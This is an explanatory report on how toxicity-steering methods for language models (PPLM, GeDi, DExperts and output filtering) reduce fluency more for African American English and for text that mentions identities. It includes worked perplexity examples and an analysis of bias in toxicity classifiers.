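# Unequal fluency costs of toxicity steering for dialect speakers and identity-related text

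## Toxicity steering, dialect and the measurement of fluency

Toxicity steering is a family of techniques for making a language model produce less abusive text. As the model writes, they make words that a classifier or a second model associates with abuse less likely, without changing the model's trained weights. Researchers ran many of the early tests on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the techniques reduced abuse. But Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that the treated models got worse at harmless text in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and at harmless text that mentions minority groups.

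One pair of prompts from their paper shows what "worse" can mean. Both prompts open the same story about a man disrespecting a woman, one in AAE and one in reference English, the variety that researchers compare AAE with. The reference English prompt ends "I told him I may be a virgin" and the AAE prompt ends "I told him I might be a Virgin". Xu and colleagues fed both to GPT-2 with GeDi, a steering method that uses a smaller model to reweight the possible next words. GPT-2 continued the reference English prompt with a readable but unfinished sentence, "so I said that she shouldn't wear". It continued the AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

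Without steering, GPT-2 had continued both prompts with sexual vulgarity, so both continuations had toxicity to remove. But a single pair proves little, because the model draws its words partly at random, and the other three methods in the paper gave readable, if odd, continuations of the same AAE prompt. The prompts also differ in more than grammar, since the AAE version calls the man by an in-group form of a slur where the reference version has "this guy". Finding out whether the pattern holds across many texts requires a measure of how well a model handles a piece of text, and a clear idea of what steering changes.

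### Where steering enters

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then draws the next token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Xu and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 50, which discards all but the fifty most probable tokens before each draw.

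Decoding-time steering changes a language model's output as the model generates text. Some methods alter the token probabilities just before the model samples each token, while others alter the internal states from which it computes those probabilities. Neither approach changes the model's weights, so a developer can add steering to a finished model, turn it off, or adjust how strongly it affects the output (the steering strength).

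The older alternatives to steering change the model itself. A developer can filter the training data, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues did with C4, a large corpus of web pages, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They dropped every document whose toxicity score exceeded a threshold and trained new models on the rest. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on nontoxic text in the hope that it forgets the toxic text. Output filtering is closer to steering, but it selects among finished drafts without changing how each one is written. In Xu and colleagues' version, the model wrote ten continuations and a classifier picked the least toxic.

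Researchers call all of these methods "detoxification" and often test them side by side, but evidence about one kind is only indirect evidence about the others. One of the four methods in Xu and colleagues' paper is fine-tuning, and Welbl and colleagues' dialect results come from models trained on filtered data.

### What counts as toxic

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Under the definition in the service's *How it Works*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Xu and colleagues gave their human raters nearly the same wording, and Welbl and colleagues adopted the definition to make their results comparable with earlier work. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the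 service's last day.

Perspective's definition of toxicity is weaker than its wide use suggests. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 241 papers that use or study the tool, points out that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, while the instructions to annotators accepted either one. It also cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on the site, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that assumes toxicity drives people away. A Perspective score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the classifier's confidence, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.5. Scores from different years may not match either, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. A later rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts,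 the standard set of test prompts, cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

Groups of people also differ in what they consider toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly drawn comment toxic. Welbl and colleagues had raised the possibility that disadvantaged groups might tolerate more offensive speech, but the survey suggests the opposite, at least for the groups it names. In the steering experiments, however, "nontoxic" text usually means text that scored low on Perspective, a tool with a record of misjudging both dialect and identity words.

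### AAE and identity mentions

African American English (AAE) has its own grammar. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "slang" and "broken English". Not every Black American speaks it, and it differs somewhat by region. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers above 30 million.

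Three features come up often in the research, and the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS, an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, has examples of each. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. Negative concord uses several negative words to express one negation, as in "I don't never have no problems". Copula absence leaves out "is" or "are", as in "He in your group?"

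The last of these looks most like a careless omission, but its rule is the best known. Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, studied recordings of peer groups in Harlem and found that AAE speakers can drop "is" and "are" exactly where standard English speakers can contract them. Standard English speakers can say "He's unfortunately here" and AAE speakers can say "He unfortunately here", but "How beautiful you're!" is ungrammatical in standard English, as "How beautiful you!" is in AAE. "She be telling people she eight", an example in APiCS's *Uses of the habitual marker*, follows two of the rules by including the habitual "be" and omitting the ordinary "is".

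If AAE follows rules, a model with enough exposure should be able to predict it, but training data contains little of it. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that AAE makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4. Written AAE on social media also includes spellings and words that are rare elsewhere. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", where "den" is "then" and "finna" marks the immediate future.

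A fair comparison needs the same message in both varieties. *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020) pairs AAE tweets with reference English versions that have the same intent, and Xu and colleagues took their dialect test data from this set. The pairing holds the content steady. However, the tweets are spontaneous writing, while crowdworkers wrote the reference versions to order, which may make those versions tidier and easier to predict.

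Identity mentions concern topic rather than dialect. An identity mention is a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", in text that need not be hostile and can be in any dialect. Welbl and colleagues distinguish "topic coverage", a model's ability to handle text about a group, from "dialect coverage", its ability to handle text by members of a group. Xu and colleagues found their identity tweets with a list of 26 words and then removed the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. The list includes "blacks", "transgenders" and "homosexual", words that many members of those groups would not choose for themselves, and a match does not show who wrote the tweet. The identity tweets also have no matched counterparts, so any comparison with reference text is between different messages.

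### Perplexity and excess loss

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss over all the tokens in the text, where the loss for each token is −ln p and p is the probability that the model gave that token. Higher perplexity means that the text was less likely under the model.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three words (red, green and blue) and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text, as if it were choosing among three equal options at every step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each does better, with a perplexity of 1.89, because it assigns the whole text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096.

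Steering is easy to add to the example. Suppose that a steering method wrongly treats "blue" as toxic and cuts its probability from 0.1 to 0.01. The freed probability has to go somewhere; shared out in proportion, it lifts red to 0.88 and green to 0.11. Compare what happens to two texts that differ only in their last word:

| Text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change in ln(perplexity) |
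|---|---|---|---|
| red red red red blue | 1.89 | 2.78 | +0.38 |
| red red red red green | 1.89 | 1.72 | −0.10 |

Without any retraining, the model got worse at one text and slightly better at the other. This is a small example of the mechanism under study, in which a harmless dialect word or the word "gay" takes the place of "blue".

Excess loss puts one number on the gap. It is the change in ln(perplexity) that steering causes on a group's text, minus the change that it causes on reference text:

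excess loss = (ln PPL steered − ln PPL unsteered, on group text) − (ln PPL steered − ln PPL unsteered, on reference text)

In the colour example, the excess loss is 0.38 − (−0.10) = 0.48. Zero means that steering hurt both kinds of text equally, and a positive value means that it hurt the group's text more. Xu and colleagues report that one method multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on identity-mention tweets and by 2.1 on reference tweets, so the excess loss is ln 4.3 − ln 2.1, or about 0.72.

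The subtraction matters because models predict AAE less well even before steering. Without detoxification, the model of Welbl and colleagues had an average loss per token of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on reference tweets (perplexities of roughly 252 and 118). If we measured only the steered model, we would attribute to steering a gap that training had already produced. Xu and colleagues plot the ratio of AAE perplexity to reference perplexity against steering strength. That ratio also has a baseline, about three without steering, so only the increase above three is due to steering.

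A ratio and an absolute difference can also disagree because the two dialects have different starting points. If steering raised the two perplexities just given from 118 to 236 for reference English and from 252 to 420 for AAE, AAE would have the larger absolute rise (168 against 118), but reference English would have the larger relative rise, since its perplexity would double while AAE's would grow by two thirds. The excess loss would then be negative (−0.18). The logarithmic version better reflects what steering did, because a doubling of perplexity means that the typical token became half as probable, whatever the starting level. The same proportional damage produces a bigger absolute rise on text that the model already predicted badly. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, and comparing a model with its unsteered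 version meets that condition.

Excess loss measures only part of the damage steering can do. This report uses "fluency cost" for the broader loss in a model's ability to predict, continue or stay on the topic of nontoxic text once steering is on. Perplexity measures prediction, but assessing the rest requires someone to read the model's output. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge it on three criteria. They used "fluency" more narrowly to mean coherence, even without correct grammar. "Topicality" meant that the continuation followed reasonably from the prompt, and "style" meant that it kept the prompt's tone, word choice and grammar.

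A response can fail on style but look fine otherwise, as when a model answers AAE in coherent reference English. Current models tend to favor reference English even without toxicity steering. After the AAE context "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* ranked "I'm going to stay in my room" above "Imma stay in my room".

A small excess loss can also be misleading. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's drafts, it raises the loss per token by at most −(ln ε)/n on a document of n tokens. For a filter that accepts one draft in ten and a document of 100 tokens, the increase is at most 0.023, even if the filter rejects every text that mentions a woman. So although a large gap is good evidence of unequal damage, a small gap is only weak evidence of its absence.

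### Who bears the cost

Toxicity steering makes a model less fluent with people who write in AAE, whatever the subject. Someone asking about bus times in AAE can get a muddled answer even though the conversation involves neither abuse nor identity. Xu and colleagues argue that such users would have to switch to reference English to get decent service, and that some would stop using the system. They infer this from how the models behaved, as their experiments did not include AAE speakers trying to use a steered system for something they needed.

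People who write about an identity, such as a gay teenager asking about coming out or a reporter describing a mosque, may or may not share it. The model may handle their dialect well but still drift off the subject because steering has made the word for that subject improbable.

People a system writes about can lose out even if they never use it, because the text others read may leave them out or treat the name of their group as improper. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

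People who write about an identity, and people who are written about, may also gain the most from steering. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so an unsteered model that has learned from it can turn a neutral mention into an insult. Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people are more likely than others to see a comment as toxic. A Muslim reader can want both fewer hostile sentences about Muslims and a model that can talk about Islam. Toxicity scores measure the drop in hostile sentences, and excess loss on identity-mention text measures some of the damage to ordinary ones. For people who are only written about, these measures are not enough unless evaluators also read what the steered model writes about them.

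## How PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and output filtering change the text

PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and output filtering all depend on a second model that separates toxic text from nontoxic text. Developers train it on online comments that people have labelled, so any mistakes in the labels about dialect or identity words carry over into the steering. PPLM uses the second model to edit the language model's internal states, GeDi and DExperts use it to reweight the candidates for the next token, and output filtering uses it to pick among finished drafts. A mistake about one harmless word can therefore make a sentence less fluent under PPLM, GeDi or DExperts, while under output filtering it only changes which draft the reader gets.

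### PPLM

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which uses a small classifier to control a large model without retraining it. The detoxification classifier was a single layer on top of GPT-2, trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition on toxic comment classification.

For every token it processes, a model like GPT-2 stores vectors called keys and values, and it needs only this cache and the latest token to predict the next one. PPLM edits the cache. Before each new token it goes through these steps:

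1. The model makes its normal prediction, and the classifier estimates the probability that the text will be nontoxic once the next token is in.
2. PPLM computes the gradient of that log probability, which is the change to the cache that would raise it fastest, and moves the cache a small distance that way. For detoxification it repeats this ten times.
3. The model predicts again from the edited cache. PPLM mixes the new probabilities with the original ones and samples the next token from the mixture.

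If H is the cache and ΔH is the total edit so far, each repetition of step 2 is

ΔH ← ΔH + η · g / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log p(nontoxic | H + ΔH)

where η is the step size, which acts as the steering strength, and γ sets how far PPLM evens out large and small gradients.

If PPLM's edits only had to satisfy the classifier, the text would soon become unrealistic, so PPLM has two safeguards. It penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the new next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. It also makes each token's final probability proportional to (new probability)^0.9 × (original probability)^0.1, so the unsteered model still influences each choice.

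Both safeguards look fairly weak in the detoxification settings. The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.01, and a word that the edit makes 100 times less likely is still 63 times less likely after the mixture (100^0.9). Detoxification also uses γ = 1, so dividing by ‖g‖ gives every step the same length in each layer, however small the gradient was. The first step therefore moves the cache as far for harmless text as for abusive text, and the KL penalty is the main thing that can pull it back afterwards.

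PPLM's output can become repetitive when the step size is too large. Dathathri and colleagues steered the prompt "The potato" towards science words at step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1. The text stayed readable up to 0.04. At 0.05 it began repeating "experiment" after a sentence, and at 0.1 it did so almost immediately. In other samples the repetition appeared at 0.03, and stopping the steering after 20 tokens eliminated it. These runs steered towards a list of words, whereas detoxification steers away from toxic text, so detoxified text may break down differently.

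In a small test on identity words in the same paper, four volunteers labelled GPT-2's continuations of "Asians", "Jews" and "Blacks", 50 for each prompt without PPLM and 50 with it. Toxic continuations fell from 15 of 150 to 10 of 150. The change was not statistically significant for any of the three prompts, and the count for "Blacks" rose from four to five. PPLM did far better on prompts that an attacker had optimised to provoke racist text, where toxic continuations fell from 318 of 500 to 23 of 500. The volunteers labelled only toxicity, so the test doesn't show whether the steered continuations still had anything to do with Asians, Jews or Black people.

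### GeDi

GeDi leaves the internal states alone and changes the probabilities of the next token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, fine-tuned GPT-2 medium into a guide model that predicts text under either of two labels, "toxic" or "nontoxic". At each step GeDi runs the guide once under each label. Let A be the probability that the guide gives, under the nontoxic label, to the text so far plus one candidate token, and let B be the same quantity under the toxic label. If both labels are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

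p(nontoxic | text so far + candidate) = A / (A + B)

and GeDi combines this with the prediction of the larger model that it is steering (the base model):

new probability ∝ base probability × p(nontoxic | text so far + candidate)^ω

Two runs of the guide cover every candidate in the vocabulary, while an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each. Krause and colleagues also raise A and B to the power s/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and s is a scale learned in training. They do this because they found it made generation more robust across lengths.

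Comparing a word's probability under the nontoxic and toxic labels is meant to cancel whatever the two labels have in common. For example, a guide that learned sentiment from film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and the negative label, so it doesn't make the word more likely in a text about something else. Dialect should cancel in the same way if it is equally common in the toxic and nontoxic training comments. If annotators marked dialect as toxic more often, dialect words have a higher probability under the toxic label, and steering makes them less likely to appear.

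The exponent ω then magnifies the remaining differences in p(nontoxic). Krause and colleagues set it to 30. If the base model finds two candidates equally likely, but one has a p(nontoxic) of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the first becomes 1.2 times as likely as the second at ω = 0.3 and about 45 million times as likely at ω = 30. This probably explains why Xu and colleagues had to lower ω to 0.3 for their perplexity tests. At 30, GeDi's perplexity on human-written text was nearly infinite, since one ordinary word with a middling score is enough to make the perplexity of a whole tweet extremely high.

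The penalty on a word also depends on what came before it, since A and B cover the whole text so far. Suppose one candidate word halves the odds of "nontoxic" and a second leaves them unchanged. If the odds so far are 19 to 1 in favour of nontoxic, p(nontoxic) is about 0.90 with the first word and 0.95 with the second. At ω = 30, this makes the first word about four times less likely relative to the second. If the odds so far are even, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.50, and the first word becomes about 190,000 times less likely relative to the second. So if the guide misclassifies a prompt as toxic because of its dialect, GeDi will steer every later word much harder, including words unrelated to dialect.

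GeDi can also remove candidate tokens entirely. It keeps every token whose p(nontoxic) exceeds 0.8, along with the highest-scoring tokens needed to reach at least 20% of the reweighted probability, and sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. A harmless word with a score of 0.7 can therefore be removed even when the base model strongly favours it.

Before GeDi appeared, *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), a study of control methods for chatbots, warned that methods that reweight tokens risk leaving the range of normal text when the weight is too strong. In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that fluency falls sharply once the strength passes a critical value, which they called "Attribute Collapse". They argue that the guide scores words that carry the attribute above the plain words that hold a sentence together. In their example, a model continues "The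 painting" while a guide steers it towards positive sentiment. The positive and negative predictions for "good" are 0.1 and 0.01, which gives "good" a score of 0.909. For "of" they are 0.03 and 0.05, which gives 0.375. A high enough exponent on these scores will produce "The painting good", even though it is ungrammatical.

To remedy this, Zhong and colleagues replace each of the guide's probabilities p with −1/ln p before applying Bayes' rule. This keeps the words in the same order but narrows the gaps between their scores, so that "good" scores 0.667 and "of" scores 0.46. In their sentiment tests on GPT-2 medium, text generated this way had a perplexity of 26.66, compared with 169.86 for GeDi. *ECO Decoding* (2025) instead sets the steering strength separately for each token, according to how spread out the probabilities of the language model and the attribute classifier are. Both methods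 are evidence that much of the lost fluency comes from applying too sharp a contrast at a fixed strength, which a developer can change.

A different fault appeared in Krause and colleagues' own detoxification runs, where some samples stopped mid-sentence. They suspected that the guide could not confidently classify a sentence as nontoxic until it was over, which favored ending early. They fixed this by biasing the guide toward the nontoxic label (a prior of about 0.88 if the toxic label's bias stays at zero) and raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.97. GeDi's unfinished "so I said that she shouldn't wear" in Xu and colleagues' study may be the same fault, although they trained their own guide.

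### DExperts

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) replace GeDi's single guide with two small models. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on comments from a second Jigsaw competition. The "expert" was trained on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic.

Each of the three models (base, expert and anti-expert) reads the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

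softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where softmax is the standard function that turns logits into probabilities. In terms of the probabilities P, P⁺ and P⁻ this is the same as

new probability ∝ P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

DExperts raises a token's score if the expert model gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert model does, and lowers the score if the expert's probability is lower. Liu and colleagues set α, which scales this change, to 2.

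An invented example shows what this can do to a dialect word. A model is continuing a message in AAE, and the next word could be "ain't" or "isn't":

| | "ain't" | "isn't" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, P | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expert, P⁺ | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Anti-expert, P⁻ | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| P⁺ / P⁻ | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| (P⁺ / P⁻)² | 0.0625 | 2.25 |
| P × (P⁺ / P⁻)² | 0.00625 | 0.1125 |

In the base model, the odds favor "ain't" by 2 to 1. After steering, they are 18 to 1 against it, a 36-fold change. Normalizing the probabilities to sum to one does not affect these odds. For the anti-expert to cause this shift, "ain't" only has to appear more often in the comments that annotators called toxic than in the others; it does not have to register as an insult.

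This sensitivity to ordinary words also makes DExperts effective. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The word "her" is harmless, but here it would probably begin a description of an assault. The anti-expert gives "her" more weight than "his", so DExperts steers away from "her", which a list of banned words could not do. But the formula treats a spurious correlation in the labels the same way as a useful signal like this one.

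To protect fluency, DExperts discards every token outside the base model's shortlist before it adds the other two models' logits. The shortlist is the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Steering can therefore reorder plausible words but can't introduce implausible ones. This filter prevents gibberish better than it preserves dialect. In the example, "isn't" is on the shortlist and replaces "ain't", which leaves a readable sentence in reference English. If "ain't" had been too rare for the shortlist, DExperts could not have produced it at any steering strength.

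Liu and colleagues also tested a version without the expert, in which the base model takes the expert's place. The formula becomes P^(1+α) / (P⁻)^α, which cubes the base model's probabilities at α = 2. If the base model gives a reference form twice the probability of a dialect form, cubing alone makes it eight times as probable. In the full version, the expert and anti-expert were both trained on online comments, so their shared informal style cancels out. Without the expert, the anti-expert is compared with a base model trained on general web pages, so a word can lose probability simply because it is typical of comments.

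### How small penalties add up

A sentence contains many choices between words, and steering acts on each one. Suppose that a reply in AAE has five places where the model must pick either an AAE form or a reference form, and that each has the same probabilities as "ain't" and "isn't" above. Treat the choices as independent and ignore all other words. The odds in favour of the AAE form are then 2 × 6^(−α), which gives:

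| α | Odds, AAE form to reference form | Chance of the AAE form at one place | Chance of the AAE form at all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% | 7% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 to 18 | 5% | 0.00004% |

At α = 0.2, the AAE form is still the most likely choice at every position, so a reader checking one word at a time would hardly notice a change, but the chance that a reply stays in AAE throughout has halved. At α = 2, that chance is about one in 2.5 million.

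In practice the choices are not independent, which probably makes the drift worse. Once the model has generated "isn't", reference forms become more likely in the rest of the sentence, even without steering.

Perplexity understates the same damage because it averages over tokens. Suppose a 20-token sentence uses the AAE form in all five places, and steering leaves the other 15 tokens alone. At α = 2, the probability of each of the five tokens falls from 67% to 5%. The sentence becomes about 330,000 times less likely, but its perplexity rises only by a factor of 1.9.

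### Output filtering

Output filtering returns the draft that a toxicity classifier scores lowest. Xu and colleagues always generated ten drafts, while Welbl and colleagues generated up to four and stopped as soon as one scored below 0.01, so their filter is less likely to replace a first draft that already scores low.

The filter only selects among drafts from the unsteered model, so it cannot produce a garbled sentence that the model would not have written by itself. But it can remove dialect features. Suppose half of the model's drafts contain some dialect feature, and the classifier rates every draft with the feature as more toxic than every draft without it. The feature then survives only when all the drafts have it, which happens 1 time in 16 with four drafts and 1 time in 1,024 with ten. Generating more drafts therefore has an effect like increasing the steering strength. A strongly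 dialectal prompt offers some protection because more of the drafts have the feature. If 90% of them do, the feature survives selection from ten drafts 35% of the time.

Filtering fails when none of the drafts is good. Xu and colleagues found that it did poorly on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely continued them with anything nontoxic. Consistent with this, Welbl and colleagues' filter reduced the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 0.44 to 0.05 on nontoxic prompts, but only from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic ones.

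Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, also does not capture the effects of filtering. Xu and colleagues left filtering out of their perplexity comparison because a filter acts after the model has assigned its probabilities, so it does not change the perplexity they computed. This would be true even of a filter that rejected every draft in AAE.

### Average costs in the DExperts paper

Liu and colleagues compared PPLM, GeDi and DExperts on the same base model, GPT-2 Large. They took 10,000 nontoxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They tested PPLM on only 1,000 prompts because it took 25 seconds per continuation. At that speed, the full set would have taken one graphics processor about 73 days.

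| Method | Probability of toxicity | Output perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.33 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.25 |

"Probability of toxicity" is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. It is a worst-case measure, so GPT-2 could score 0.520 with far less than half of its output toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 3% of continuations being toxic would be enough.

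On these averages, DExperts is clearly the best of the three. It cut toxicity most, and its output perplexity rose by 27%, while GeDi's more than doubled. Crowdworkers who compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts rated DExperts as fluent as plain GPT-2. DExperts also cut the probability of toxicity from 0.515 to 0.111 on GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues could access only through an interface that showed the 100 most likely tokens.

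The PPLM row, which shows a loss of fluency and almost no drop in toxicity, is less reliable. Welbl and colleagues quote a much better result from *RealToxicityPrompts*, in which PPLM cut GPT-2's probability of toxicity on nontoxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.17, and they measured a fall from 0.44 to 0.25 on their own model. Liu and colleagues retrained the PPLM classifier to fit a larger base model and chose PPLM's settings on just twenty prompts, so poor settings seem a likely cause of the weak result. Changes in Perspective are a less likely cause. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the published continuations with a newer version of Perspective. The toxicity levels changed, but GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts kept almost the same relative positions.

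GeDi's perplexity of 60.03 also conflicts with an earlier result. In Krause and colleagues' test, human raters gave GeDi's text a quality score of 3.44 out of 4, slightly above the 3.23 for unsteered GPT-2. That test used greedy decoding, which always takes the single most likely token, while Liu and colleagues sampled at random from the likely ones. Random sampling can pick odd words that GeDi has made more likely, even when they aren't the top choice. Zhong and colleagues also sampled and got a high perplexity for GeDi, so the good result under greedy decoding probably does not carry over to sampling. Part of the gap may also come from GeDi's recommended penalty on repeated words, which Liu and colleagues used and which can itself make text less predictable.

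None of these figures is broken down by dialect or topic, and the prompts could hardly have supported a breakdown by dialect. They come from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. If AAE were as rare there as the estimate for C4 (0.07% of documents), 10,000 prompts would include about seven in AAE. Even if steering raised the perplexity on each of those seven by 1,000, the overall average would rise by only 0.7. The "nontoxic" prompts were also chosen by their Perspective scores, which would have excluded any AAE prompt that Perspective wrongly rated as toxic.

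Output perplexity also differs from the perplexity used to calculate excess loss. Liu and colleagues measured output perplexity by having a larger model, GPT-2 XL, score text that the steered model wrote. For excess loss, the steered model scores text that a person wrote. A steered model that answers every AAE message in bland reference English will have low output perplexity, because GPT-2 XL predicts such text well, but its perplexity on real AAE may be very high.

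Output perplexity can also miss ordinary losses of fluency. When Dathathri and colleagues steered sentiment with PPLM, without choosing the best of several samples, output perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8, but human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

In their ethics statement, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities and in text by racial minorities, with a real possibility of "backfiring against its very aim of fairness and inclusive dialogue". They also hope that later systems will adapt to individual users, such as people who use reclaimed slurs. To address the bias, they had people judge toxicity in addition to using Perspective scores. This improves the measurement of the output, but they still trained the anti-expert, which models the text to avoid, on 160,000 comments that annotators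 had labelled as toxic.

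## Why toxicity classifiers score dialect and identity words as toxic

The labelled comments that steering depends on can lead a classifier to associate harmless features with toxicity in two ways. The first is annotation bias, where raters who don't know AAE mark harmless AAE as offensive and the classifier reproduces their mistakes. The second is sampling bias, which can arise even when every label is right. Abuse aimed at gay people often contains the word "gay", so if the comments include a lot of that abuse and little ordinary conversation about gay people, a classifier will learn to score the word itself as toxic.

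### Identity words

Suppose that raters label 10,000 comments without making any mistakes and find 1,000 of them toxic. The word "gay" appears in 5% of the toxic comments and 1% of the nontoxic ones:

| | Toxic | Nontoxic | Odds that a comment is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 to 9 |
| Comments with "gay" | 50 | 90 | 5 to 9 |

Bayes' rule gives the same odds. They start at 1 to 9, and the word multiplies them by 5% / 1% = 5, so the probability that a comment is toxic rises from 10% to 36%. Most comments with the word are still harmless, and a classifier that used only this word would label them nontoxic. But if a comment with the word also contains another weak sign that doubles the odds, they become 10 to 9 and the classifier labels it toxic.

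Steering can be more sensitive to such a word. GeDi normally starts from even odds instead of 1 to 9, so the same word would move the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of toxic.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early classifiers at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The classifiers were trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The table shows these percentages for several terms. The last column assumes that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set from the same source.

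| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

To reduce the skew, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 extracts from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, half harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything") and half abusive ("I hate all ..."), varying the identity term. The added extracts reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by 29% and hardly changed performance on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random extracts did not reduce the differences. This is good evidence that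 the skewed sample was a cause, although most of the difference between terms remained.

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. "Some people are Muslim" scored 46%, and the same sentence scored 28% with "Jewish" and 4% with "Christian".

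### AAE

Wrong labels can produce the same pattern. Suppose that in the same 10,000 comments, the dialect word "finna" appears in 1% of toxic comments and 1% of nontoxic ones (10 and 90 comments), so it carries no information about toxicity. If raters who don't know the word mark a third of the 90 as toxic, 40 of the comments containing it are labelled toxic and 60 nontoxic. The word now appears in 3.9% of all comments labelled toxic and 0.7% of the rest, a ratio of 5.8, which is slightly higher than the ratio for "gay". Testing the classifier on more comments labelled by the same raters won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistakes.

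Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for this pattern in two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 from 2017 and one of about 100,000 from 2018. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model of word use built from geolocated tweets and census data. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the 2017 set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the 2018 set (0.35).

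Classifiers trained on these sets made the same association. Among tweets that raters had not marked as offensive, the 2017 classifier labeled 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the reference English ones. For the "abusive" label in the 2018 set, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. This gap did not show up in overall accuracy. The 2017 classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on reference English (87.5%), presumably because raters had marked most of the AAE tweets as offensive and the classifier labeled them the same way. The false positive rates for AAE may be too low, since a harmless tweet that raters marked as offensive doesn't count as a false positive.

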